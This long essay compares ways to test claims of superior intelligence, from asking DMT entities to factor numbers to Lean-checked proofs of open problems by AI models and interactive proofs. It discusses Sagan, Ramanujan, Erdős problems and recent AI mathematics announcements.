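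The version with two subjects is the best of the three. One person gives the beings a number that nobody else knows, and a second person, who has not seen it, later asks them for a factor. A correct answer would favour the view that both people visited a shared world rather than private ones. The second person could not have found the factor through better arithmetic, because they don't know which number to factor. Rodriguez preferred a factor to a simple message to rule out extrasensory perception between the two people. A factor doesn't fully rule this out, since the first person might have factored the number under the drug and passed on the answer by extrasensory perception. A more ordinary worry is that the first person might just tell the second. The experiment therefore needs two people who cannot communicate, and preferably a number chosen by someone else.

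### Why 23,467 is too small

Rodriguez wanted a number that no normal person could factor unaided, though he conceded that a savant might. His example, 23,467 = 31 × 757, is much too easy. Not counting 2, 3 and 5, trial division reaches 31 in eight short divisions. Someone good at mental arithmetic could do that in the roughly five minutes Rodriguez allows for contact with the beings.

He also says that a single positive result is enough, so the experiment needs few subjects. That is wrong when the number to be factored is this small, because one success in 20 sessions could easily be a lucky guess. A user who guesses at random in each session from the 36 primes that could be the smaller factor has a 1 − (35/36)²⁰ chance, or about 43 per cent, of being right at least once. A user who leaves out 2, 3 and 5 and never repeats a guess has a 20/33 chance, or about 61 per cent.

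Rodriguez kept his numbers short because most people can hold only five to nine items in mind. He could have stayed within that limit and reduced the role of luck by using nine-digit semiprimes. The smaller factor of such a number could be any of the 3,401 primes up to 31,622, so 20 blind guesses would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. But any phone can factor a nine-digit number instantly, so the tester would still have to be sure that the user had not seen the number before being searched and supervised.

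### Gwern's longer numbers

The writer Gwern's redesign, in *DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate*, uses numbers of 400 to 800 digits. The user can memorise the number in advance, and Gwern guesses that learning to do so would take about 30 hours of practice. Memorising the answer is harder, because the prime factors have about as many digits between them as the number itself and the user has to learn them during the experience. The record for memorising digits spoken at one per second rose from 128 in 2001 to 456 in 2015, so 800 digits would be too many even for a champion. Gwern therefore suggests falling back on a 400-digit number and memorising one factor of about 200 digits.

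Time is another difficulty, which Gwern does not discuss. At one digit per second, saying a 400-digit number takes six minutes and 40 seconds, which is longer than Rodriguez's five minutes. A 200-digit reply would add more than three minutes. The exchange would fit only if the beings could read the number in the user's thoughts, as some users believe they can.

Gwern says that once the user has one large factor, finishing the factorisation takes little computation. This is certainly true for a semiprime, but less certain for a number from a public random source, which Gwern recommends for the shorter challenges. The largest prime factor of a random 400-digit number has about 250 digits on average, leaving about 150 digits, which a server could factor within days. Even if the remainder were a 200-digit product of two large primes, factoring it would take roughly 16 core-years by the number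 field sieve formula, compared with about 700 million for a hard 400-digit number. So the claim holds up well at 400 digits. A random 800-digit number would leave about 300 digits on average, and factoring those could cost millions of dollars.

Factoring the number completely matters less than Gwern suggests, however. Gwern expects other people to be unimpressed by a single factor and astonished by the complete list, but anyone can check a single factor by dividing. People who remain unconvinced will want to know who made the number and when the user learned the factor, and they can't learn either from the remaining factors.

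With a semiprime, the user could bring back even less. In 1996 Don Coppersmith published a method for quickly recovering a prime factor from about half of its digits. The first 100 digits of either 200-digit prime factor would therefore be enough to factor a 400-digit semiprime, and 100 digits is within the 2001 memory record.

### Whether anyone has run the test

Gwern estimated in 2015 that a few attempts would cost less than $1,000, but knew of nobody who had tried. Gwern assumed that one session in five produces a being, a figure taken from Rodriguez, and that the user remembers to ask in a quarter to a third of those sessions. The second figure came from experiments in which people who knew they were dreaming tried to signal with their eyes. A user would therefore get to ask only once every 15 to 20 sessions, which Gwern found discouraging.

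Singing to the Plants' *Testing the Spirits* gives a second-hand account of one informal attempt, in which James Kent, a former magazine editor and longtime sceptic about the beings, asked a DMT elf for a prime factor of 23,788. He got a vision of an undulating Twinkie, an American snack cake, on a rotating lotus. The number is even, so "2" would have been correct. Kent could see that for himself, so a correct answer would have been no evidence for the elf, and one strange image is hardly evidence against it.

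Researchers in a new programme plan to question the beings in other ways. UC Irvine's *A new theory says DMT entities might be real* (2026) says that Andrew Gallimore, Donald Hoffman and Niffe Hermansson wrote a preprint called *Traces of the Other*. The programme's sessions would be much longer than usual. The Debrief's *DMT Users Have Described Encounters with Non-Human Intelligences for Decades* says they could last up to an hour, while Neuroscience News' *The Mathematical Architecture of Altered Consciousness* says several hours. Either length would give a user time to recite 400 digits.

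The Debrief describes two planned experiments. In one, a computer in a sealed room shows either blue or yellow, and the user tries to learn the colour from a being. In the other, two isolated users try to pass a random word between them through a being they both meet. This resembles the storage version of Rodriguez's experiment with two subjects. Neither The Debrief nor the programme's description, Trace Institute's *Traces of the Other*, mentions factoring.

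The colour experiment has an advantage over factoring, because no improvement in the user's arithmetic could reveal the colour of a hidden screen. But a user who guesses will be right half the time, so an uncooperative being could spoil the experiment. If a being gives the right colour in one trial out of ten and the user guesses in the other nine, the user will be right 55 per cent of the time, and the researchers will need about 600 trials for a reasonable chance of distinguishing this from luck. A correct factorisation of a 617-digit number would stand out even if it came only once in 600 requests. The Debrief reports that the researchers cannot guarantee the beings' cooperation, which is a good reason to add a factoring test.

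### Why an answer might not come

If no answer comes back, the beings may not exist or may be unable to factor the number. They may be able to factor it but refuse, or they may not understand the question. The question or the answer may also get lost on the way.

Rodriguez carefully considers how messages could be misunderstood or lost, but says much less about the beings refusing to answer. The user may be too intoxicated to ask properly, the unknown medium between user and being may distort the message, and the beings may not use our numbers. Each problem can affect both the question and the answer.

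Survey evidence suggests that lost messages would be common. Lawrence and colleagues found some memory loss in 15.4 per cent of all the accounts they read. The user and the being both communicated in only about a quarter of the encounters, and in almost half, only the being did. The user had set out to meet the being in just 2.2 per cent. So a user who comes back without a factor may never have asked for one.

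Easy questions would help a tester tell these failures apart. The user could start with a worked example, such as 6 = 2 × 3, then ask about 15, 91 and a five-digit number before the hard one. If correct answers came back for the short numbers but stopped as the numbers grew, the beings probably could not factor the larger ones. If nothing came back even for 15, the message probably got lost, or the beings misunderstood or refused. Because the user can factor 15 without help, a correct answer would not be evidence about the beings, but it would show that the user could still ask a question and remember a reply.

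Refusal is the hardest of these to identify, because a being that cannot answer may pretend it doesn't want to. Alexander's short story *Universal Love, Said The Cactus Person* is about the opposite mistake. The narrator asks a cactus person and a big green bat for the factors of RSA-100. The cactus person says only "Universal love" and the bat mostly "Transcendent joy". The narrator argues that a correct answer would persuade people that the beings are real, so more people would come to listen to them and there would be more universal love. The bat replies that lovers do not love to increase the amount of love in the world.

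The narrator loses his temper and suggests that the beings are too stupid to factor the number. The bat compares him to a driver who has forgotten that he can leave his car and keeps looking for a dashboard button that will let him out. The bat refuses to factor the number until he gets out of the car, and he says he can't get out until it does. After he wakes up, the cactus person counts on his spines and asks whether the answer was a pair of primes he names, and the bat says it got the same pair.

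Readers learn that the beings could factor the number, but the narrator never finds out, so he has the same evidence as if they couldn't. The bat's condition doesn't help him, since he can't tell whether he has met it. The story shows that beings who are able to answer may still stay silent, though it gives no reason to think that real silences usually have this explanation. It also shows why refusal is hard to predict. The narrator assumes that anyone who values universal love will do what produces more of it, but these beings don't reason that way.

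### How much silence counts

How strongly silence counts against an able being depends on how likely such a being would be to answer. If there is no able being, silence is practically certain when the number has 617 digits. If there is one and it answers with probability r, silence has probability 1 − r. Each silence therefore multiplies the odds that an able being exists by the likelihood ratio, 1 − r.

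| Chance that an able being answers | Odds left after one silence | Odds left after ten silences |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.00000001% |

Two or three silences are enough to make the being's existence very doubtful if a real one would usually answer, but even ten barely lower the probability if it would almost never answer.

The last column assumes that the being decides anew each time whether to answer. One that refuses on principle will refuse every time, so asking it again teaches the tester nothing. Suppose the tester thinks that an able being is equally likely to be the kind that always answers or the kind that never does. The first silence halves the odds that there is an able being, and the next nine don't change them. Repeated requests are more informative if each session brings a different being. *Break Out of the Simulation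 Day* describes many beings, including jesters, robots and dealers in used alien spaceships, and such a varied group would be unlikely to all refuse for the same reason.

A tester who has no idea how often the beings would answer might first treat every response rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Gwern calculates that after ten unanswered requests, the 95 per cent range runs from 0 to 28 per cent. Beings that answered 28 per cent of requests would still ignore ten in a row about once in 27 tries. Bringing the upper limit below 5 per cent would take 71 unanswered requests. A user who manages to ask only once in 15 to 20 sessions would need more than a thousand sessions, which few people are likely to attempt.

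These calculations apply to beings that have promised nothing. If a claimant says, "My guide will factor any number you send me by Friday", and no answer comes, the tester has good evidence against that claim, though the guide may still exist. The people who wrote to Carl Sagan invited him to ask their extraterrestrials anything, so the lack of a proof counted for more against them than it would against a DMT user who had only described an elf. Claims about the being's powers also matter. An all-knowing being would know the factors and understand the question, so someone who claims the being is all-knowing can explain its silence only by saying that it refused or that a message was lost.

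It is best to agree beforehand on the terms, including the number's size, the deadline and what will count as a failure. Otherwise the claimant can make an excuse for a failure after the deadline, for example by saying that the guide dislikes mathematics.

### Beings that refuse to be tested

Some claimants will say that testing the being is wrong. The best-known rule against such tests is in Deuteronomy, which forbids the Israelites to test God as they did at Massah. According to Exodus, they had run out of water there and asked whether God was among them. In Matthew and Luke, Jesus cites the rule when the devil challenges him to jump from the temple and let angels catch him.

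The rule makes sense within a relationship of trust. Hiring a detective to follow a faithful husband harms the marriage, whatever the detective reports. But the rule covers only how to treat God, not elves or extraterrestrials, and it has authority only for people who already accept that God gave it. It cannot help a tester decide whether a claimed being exists.

The Bible also contains tests that God passes. In the Book of Judges, Gideon asks for a fleece to be wet with dew while the ground around it stays dry. The next night he asks for the reverse, which addresses the suspicion that wool holds water longer than soil. In the First Book of Kings, Elijah and the prophets of Baal each prepare a sacrifice and call on their god to send fire, on terms the crowd has accepted in advance. When Baal has not answered by noon, Elijah mockingly suggests that the god may be deep in thought, travelling,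 or asleep. A silent being's defenders could offer any of these excuses seriously.

The usual complaint about such excuses is that they protect the claim from every possible result. In 1950 the philosopher Antony Flew retold a story about two explorers who find flowers growing in a jungle clearing. One says that a gardener must tend it. They keep watch, put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but no gardener appears. The believer decides that the gardener is invisible, intangible and scentless. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one.

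A reader commenting on Qualia Computing's *Estimated Cost of the DMT Machine Elves Prime Factorization Experiment* similarly argued that a superior intelligence could prove itself fairly easily, so one that refuses is "inherently suspect". The reader compared this to the prize that the magician James Randi offered for a demonstration of supernatural powers under agreed conditions, which nobody ever won. The argument is persuasive when somebody wants to be believed, as applicants for Randi's prize presumably did, but it is weaker for a being that doesn't care what humans think of it.

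The complaint is partly right, because asking more questions cannot refute a being that never answers. But silence is still evidence against the claim that such a being exists, willing or not. Suppose the tester starts by giving a willing being and an unwilling being each a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing, for a total of two in a thousand. Enough silence rules out the willing being and lowers the total to about one in a thousand. The unwilling being is still possible, but hardly more probable than at the start. A claimant who switches from the willing being to the unwilling one has given up half of the original claim's probability.

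Silence is more revealing when the source answers other questions. Sagan almost always got an answer when he asked whether humans should be good, but never got a proof when he asked for one. An ordinary person would respond that way, but so would a wise being that considered proofs beneath it. Singing to the Plants questions whether it matters if the spirits know mathematics and suggests asking them how to help heal a broken person instead. That may well be a better question for someone who wants help, but people can give moving answers to it without help from spirits.

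A tester can separate the two explanations by mixing questions whose answers the user already knows with questions whose answers the user doesn't know but the tester can check. If the source is the user's own mind, the correct answers should stop where the user's knowledge stops. A being that dislikes tests should be as reluctant to factor 15 as to factor a 617-digit number. It should also be willing to help when a question is not just a test. For example, a being that wants to heal people would have a reason to describe an unknown treatment that works, and doctors could check it, although not quickly. If a source talks freely about healing, factors 15 without complaint and never supplies anything useful that the user didn't know, a dislike of tests is a poor explanation for its silence on the harder questions.

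The surveys cannot show whether DMT beings behave like this, because so few users asked them anything. Lawrence and colleagues found a message, task or insight in 46 per cent of encounters but a prediction in only 0.3 per cent, or six cases. In Davis's (2020) survey of 2,561 people who had met beings, 69 per cent said they had received a message and 19 per cent a prediction, according to Mago and colleagues. The rates for predictions probably differ because Lawrence and colleagues used Reddit posts, whose writers chose what to mention, while a questionnaire can ask about predictions directly. Predictions would be the easiest of these messages to check, but both figures count only how many people reported one, not how many predictions came true.

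## Proofs and open problems as tests of wider reasoning

A correct factorisation is evidence of little beyond skill at factoring. Carl Sagan asked people who claimed contact with extraterrestrials to get a mathematical proof from them, which usually takes more varied reasoning. Someone proving a new theorem has to work out which smaller results would help, and often has to borrow a method from another branch of mathematics. If the tester chooses an open problem, one that nobody has publicly solved, the claimant also can't copy a published solution.

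Some proofs need little wider reasoning. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that anyone who colours every whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue must give the same colour to all three numbers in some trio with a² + b² = c². Their software checked an enormous number of cases and produced a 200-terabyte proof. The software was about as specialised as a factoring program, so a tester interested in wider reasoning should avoid problems that such a search could settle.

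### Finding a proof and checking one

In a fully formal proof, every line is either an assumption stated at the start or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Take 2 + 2 = 4. Let S mean "the number after", so that 2 is SS0 and 4 is SSSS0, and assume two rules for addition: x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y). The proof is then

SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0.

The first two steps use the second rule and the last step uses the first. A computer, or a person who had no idea what S or + meant, could check the proof by comparing patterns of symbols. So checking a formal proof is mechanical, and the work grows only modestly as the proof gets longer.

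On 20 March 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel described an imaginary machine in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. The machine receives a statement and a number n, and has to decide whether the statement has a proof n symbols long. It can always do this by trying every string of that length, but with 50 different symbols there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols. Gödel wrote φ(n) for the number of steps the best possible machine would need in the worst case, and asked how fast φ(n) grows.

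He thought that φ(n) might grow only in proportion to n or n². If it grew like n², a search for a proof of 1,000 symbols would take some fixed multiple of a million steps. Mathematicians could then leave yes-or-no questions to the machine. They would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, thinking further about the problem would be pointless.

Von Neumann died the following February, and no reply is known. In modern terms, Gödel's problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, including factoring. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In October 2026 OpenAI released what it called a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which conjectures a minimum for how long any algorithm must take to solve one of these problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports the company's view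 that this reopens questions about how quickly computers could do such tasks. Even if the disproof is correct, it doesn't answer Gödel's question, because a method could beat the conjectured limit and still be too slow to be practical.

If Gödel's hope had come true, finding a proof of reasonable length would be a poor test of a superior mind, because anyone with a computer could do it.

### Sagan's request for a short proof

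Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. A referee's questions that summer exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in September 1994. Their two papers, published in 1995, run to about 130 pages and depend on decades of earlier work. After that, a correspondent could have answered Sagan's request by citing the papers if it had not specified a "short" proof.

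Fermat's theorem may not have a short proof. Some short statements have only enormously long ones. To see why, suppose a machine could calculate, from the length of any statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. It could then find out whether a statement has a proof by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no machine can do this for all statements, so no machine can calculate such a limit. The argument doesn't show that Fermat's theorem is one of the statements with only very long proofs, but nobody can rule it out. An honest and very able being might therefore have had no short proof to send Sagan, and its failure to answer would prove little.

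Another problem with Goldbach's conjecture is that it may be false or impossible to prove. If it is false, the being could reply with a counterexample, an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so the counterexample would have to be larger. Confirming it by the obvious method would mean subtracting tens of quadrillions of primes from it, one at a time, and checking that the result was never prime.

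Sagan could also have had a lot of trouble checking an answer. After a prize for proving Fermat's theorem was announced in 1908, amateurs sent in hundreds of attempts within a year. The mathematician Edmund Landau reportedly had reply cards printed with blanks for the page and line of the first mistake, which he had his students fill in. A tester can avoid this by asking, instead of for a short proof, for a formal one of any length, which a computer can check.

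### What a proof assistant checks and what it leaves to people

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. The writer usually gives brief instructions, which Lean expands into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. As SiliconANGLE (2026) notes, nobody then has to trust whoever wrote the proof, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem.

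The formal statement of a theorem is easy to get wrong. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem carelessly might write that no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. That is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A claimant could then submit a valid Lean refutation of this statement without refuting the actual theorem.

Ambiguity in the original problem causes subtler trouble. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, mention a problem by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that depends on the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that the set contains. An AI system disproved the claim on one reading of "density" and proved it on another. The claim is still open on a third reading.

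People also have to check the assumptions. A claimant can "prove" anything in Lean by adding the conclusion as an axiom, or by writing "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean accept a gap in the proof. Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, so this is easy to catch if someone looks. Adamczewski and Bloom used a stricter checker called Comparator. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms, requires the statement to match the tester's own copy exactly, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. The tester still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed-off computing environment where the check runs.

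A Lean check also covers only the Lean proof, not any written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the expression x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a proof of this that wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². (At x = 0, the expression equals 1 but this product equals −1.) They then asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which Lean accepted even though the written proof was still wrong.

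They found the same kind of mismatch in a far more important result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased AI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down. It published a paper and a Lean proof. One estimate in the paper requires control over four extra derivatives (the rate of change, the rate of change of that, and so on), while the closest Lean version requires five. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean check gives no assurance that the paper is right, though they do not claim that it is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

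The mismatch matters less to a tester than to a mathematician. If the test was to prove a certain statement, a valid Lean proof of that statement passes, regardless of what is in the paper. Mathematicians usually also want to know why the statement is true. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the 166-page paper is technically correct, but James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any understanding out of it.

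### Ramanujan's letter to Hardy

On 16 January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk at the Madras Port Trust, sent several pages of formulas to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, who had to judge a stranger's work with almost no proofs to check. Hardy already knew a few of the formulas and proved others with some effort, but some were unlike anything he had seen.

A sceptic could test many of the formulas with arithmetic. One of them says that

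1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + …))) = e^(2π/5) × (√((5 + √5)/2) − (1 + √5)/2)

where the fraction on the left goes on for ever. Both sides come to 0.99813604, and they continue to agree for as many digits as anyone cares to work out. This isn't a proof, but two unrelated expressions would hardly match to dozens of digits by accident.

Arithmetic is less reliable when a formula covers infinitely many cases, as another claim in the letter shows. Dividing 1 by the endless series 1 − 2x + 2x⁴ − 2x⁹ + … gives a new series that begins 1 + 2x + 4x² + 8x³ + 14x⁴. Ramanujan claimed that the number in front of xⁿ is always the whole number nearest to

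(cosh(π√n) − sinh(π√n)/(π√n)) / 4n

where cosh and sinh are standard functions built from powers of e. For n = 4 the formula gives 14.07, which rounds correctly to 14. It is right for every n from 1 to 19. For n = 20 it gives 7,336.52, which rounds to 7,337, but the true number is 7,336. A tester who stopped after nineteen successes would have accepted a false claim. It was a very good mistake, though, and Hardy later said that it led to their joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum.

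Ramanujan also wrongly claimed that his formula for the number of primes below any given number had a negligible error.

Hardy decided that Ramanujan was genuine partly because he thought great mathematicians were more common than frauds with the extraordinary skill needed to invent such formulas. He could also keep testing Ramanujan, who came to Cambridge in 1914 and stayed for about five years. Putting new questions to him in person protected against copied results much better than any letter could.

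Ramanujan reportedly said that Namagiri, his family's goddess, gave him formulas in dreams. If she did, he was only passing them on, and Hardy could not have discovered this by checking them. The mistakes in some formulas count a little against a divine source, unless the goddess was fallible or Ramanujan misremembered some dreams. The formulas also did not show that Ramanujan was brilliant in general. He had earlier lost a college scholarship because he neglected every subject except mathematics.

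### Open problems and AI systems

AI companies now make claims like those of Sagan's correspondents, but they often supply proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom list several reasons why outsiders find these claims hard to assess, mostly following a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. The companies announce successes but not failures, often don't disclose the cost, and leave it unclear how much human mathematicians helped or how much of the solution had already been published.

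Even a problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that the model GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems that had been open for decades. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. This was an innocent case of the prior-knowledge loophole, and finding the papers was still useful.

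In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, published a much better controlled test. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, all open as of August, from more than 600 on his site. He looked for problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five AI models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. The models had no network connection, but they could use an offline library of mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

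A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, proving one conjecture for $247 and disproving another for $218. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. The testers had underestimated Astra's prices, so its failed attempts ended up costing $545 to $572 each. To correct for this, they left out a third solution, which had cost $405.

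Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various settings. Counting these, it solved five of the conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved two of the five every time it tried, but two others only once in three attempts. It tried another 56 conjectures two to five times each, without success. These results are less comparable than those of the main test, but they show that Astra can fail once at a conjecture it is able to solve.

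The extra solution that had cost $405 settled a question that Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. Two such sets are {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}, and the largest number in the second is only 7. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that there is no such fraction. A single example could not confirm this, because each example rules out only fractions above a certain size. Most open problems also can't be settled by a single example, which is why Epoch asked for formal proofs instead of objects that a simple program could check.

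A failure on an open problem is normally hard to interpret because nobody knows whether anyone could solve it. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October. So at least 15 of the 66 that Astra failed to solve within the budget were solvable, and the other models' failures on all 17 were due to their own limits or the budget. Testers can no longer use those 17 as open problems, however.

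A solver can't repeat a published solution to an open problem, but it may still be able to draw most of a solution from published work. One of Astra's results from August 2026 depended on a step that, according to Scientific American, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Human mathematicians also combine old ideas, so this doesn't disqualify the result, but the advance is smaller than it first looked.

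Useful work may also exist in private notes, which a tester cannot search. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research that surrounded the Navier–Stokes announcement. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies.

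The First Proof project used ten problems that its organisers had already solved but not published. This guarantees that the problems have solutions, but the answers could leak. Informal proofs also take a lot of work to check. In the second round, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three experts on each. In the first round, OpenAI said that at least five of its ten attempts were probably right, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts rejected one that the company had been confident about.

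On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, far more than thirty experts could review. The manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, were produced by the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

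The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others. Three out of 722 is a small share, but it reflects only errors found within a day. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he thought seven of them relevant and that only one had a Lean proof.

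By the end of November, about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the release to be correct or fixable, but expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, so that others could judge the successes against them.

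The formally checked results are strong evidence that the model can do research mathematics, as long as the formal statements are faithful to the original problems. They also cover many areas, from geometry to theoretical computer science, so they show much wider ability than factoring does. The unchecked results are weaker evidence, and a proof that nobody outside the company can read is weaker still. Later in October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, another Millennium Prize Problem, but kept it private while a committee of physicists considered what to do with it. Until others can examine it, a tester has only the company's word. Even the best of these results answer questions that somebody had already posed, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of research.

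### Comparing the tests

A tester can estimate beforehand how hard it will be to factor a number or find a hash collision. Finding a collision in SHA-256, which has 256-bit outputs, by trying inputs at random would take around 2¹²⁸ tries, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Nobody can make such an estimate for an open problem. The table assumes that the tester makes a fresh challenge for the first two tests and searches the literature before setting either kind of proof.

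| Test | Cost to produce | Cost to check | Risk of prior knowledge | Breadth of ability shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors of a 617-digit semiprime | Beyond published methods on existing machines | One multiplication | Very low, unless whoever made the number kept its primes | Factoring only |
| Collision in SHA-256 | About 3 × 10³⁸ tries | Two runs of the hash function | Very low, since nobody has an answer to leak | Finding collisions only |
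| Formal proof of an open problem | Unpredictable: Astra's two successes cost $218 and $247, and 66 attempts failed | Some computer time, plus an expert's reading of the statement | Moderate, since parts of a solution may be in old papers or private notes | Research mathematics and skill at formalising it |
| Informal proof of an open problem | Unpredictable, but usually less than for a formal proof | Days to months of experts' time, and they may still miss errors | Moderate, for the same reason | Research mathematics and, if readers can follow it, skill at explaining it |

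## Questioning in rounds when no short answer can be checked

A tester can check factors, hash collisions and formal proofs alone afterwards, but some claims come with nothing that can be checked this way. In the fable that Aaronson learned from the computer scientist Steven Rudich and retold in 2006, a man who claims to be God offers to prove it at chess. He beats Garry Kasparov, but the onlookers concede only that he is good at chess. The man replies that it is mathematically impossible to beat him when he plays White, and invites them to try every possible sequence of moves.

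Someone in the crowd objects that there are more sequences of moves than atoms in the universe. Even if the man won a game every day for a century, he would have won fewer than 37,000, and some untried sequence might still beat him. His opponents also wouldn't choose their moves at random, and the reply that refutes his strategy might look so bad that no human would try it. Winning games therefore shows only that he is better than the people he has played.

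A written strategy would not help, because it would need an answer to everything Black might do, and nobody knows a short substitute. Aaronson explains how the man could still convince a crowd of mortals, which the objector thinks is impossible. By asking a short series of random questions, each following up his last answer, the crowd can become as confident as it likes that White has a winning strategy, or catch him lying. Theorists conjecture that convincing the crowd by lecturing alone would take him longer than the age of the universe. With real chess, the questions would probably expose him, since most strong players believe that perfect play leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it.

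### How random questions can convince

One of Aaronson's readers preferred a simpler example. Suppose Ben is colour-blind and has a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him. Anna says she can tell them apart. Ben puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to Anna and asks whether he did. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would almost certainly make a mistake within twenty rounds. Twenty correct answers would convince Ben, although none of them is a certificate, because an answer such as "You swapped them" proves nothing to someone who didn't see the coin.

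*MIP\* = RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) describes a mathematical version with two networks of dots joined by lines. If they are the same network drawn in two ways, a list matching the dots of one to those of the other is a certificate. If they are different, nobody knows a short certificate that works in general. But the tester can secretly pick one, shuffle its dots and ask which network it was. Someone with enough computing power can always answer correctly if the networks are different, but can only guess if they are the same.

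Both are examples of an *interactive proof*, in which a weak tester checks a claim by putting random questions to a powerful, untrusted *prover*. If the claim is true, some prover must be able to make the tester accept with a probability of at least 2/3, and if it is false, no prover may be able to do so with a probability above 1/3. The tester can make both kinds of error as rare as needed by repeating the questioning and taking the majority verdict. The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* quotes a 1985 paper by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, who required only the tester's part to be easy and set no limit on the prover's computing time.

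Theorists at first expected interactive proofs to be only slightly more powerful than written ones. Babai's 1990 paper *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* uses a fable of his own to describe what changed their minds. King Arthur orders Merlin, who can solve anything but whom nobody trusts, to marry 150 knights to 150 ladies so that every couple like each other. Merlin proves that this is impossible by pointing out 79 knights who, between them, like only 78 ladies. Arthur then wants the knights seated at the Round Table so that no neighbours fight. This is impossible too, but Merlin has no short way to prove it, and Arthur locks him in a cave.

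On 13 December 1989 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan emailed colleagues the kind of proof Merlin needs, an interactive proof that could deal with problems such as Arthur's seating plan. On 26 December Adi Shamir announced that he had extended the method to the whole of *PSPACE*. This class contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computer takes. A computer can reuse memory, so it can work through a huge number of chess games one after another without needing much of it. Theorists already knew that interactive proofs could not go beyond PSPACE, so Shamir's result showed that they can handle exactly the problems in PSPACE, which is usually written IP = PSPACE.

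The theorem is about how work grows with the size of the problem, so applying it to chess requires boards of any size. The blog post *Heh* points out that on an n-by-n board with no limit on the length of a game, working out who wins is one of the hardest problems that computers can solve in exponential time, and probably lies outside PSPACE. If the rules cap the number of moves at some polynomial in n, the problem is in PSPACE, and a tester can check the claim "White can force a win" in a polynomial number of rounds. Ordinary chess already has a cap, because a game ends in a draw after 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so no game can last 9,000 moves.

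### The sum-check protocol

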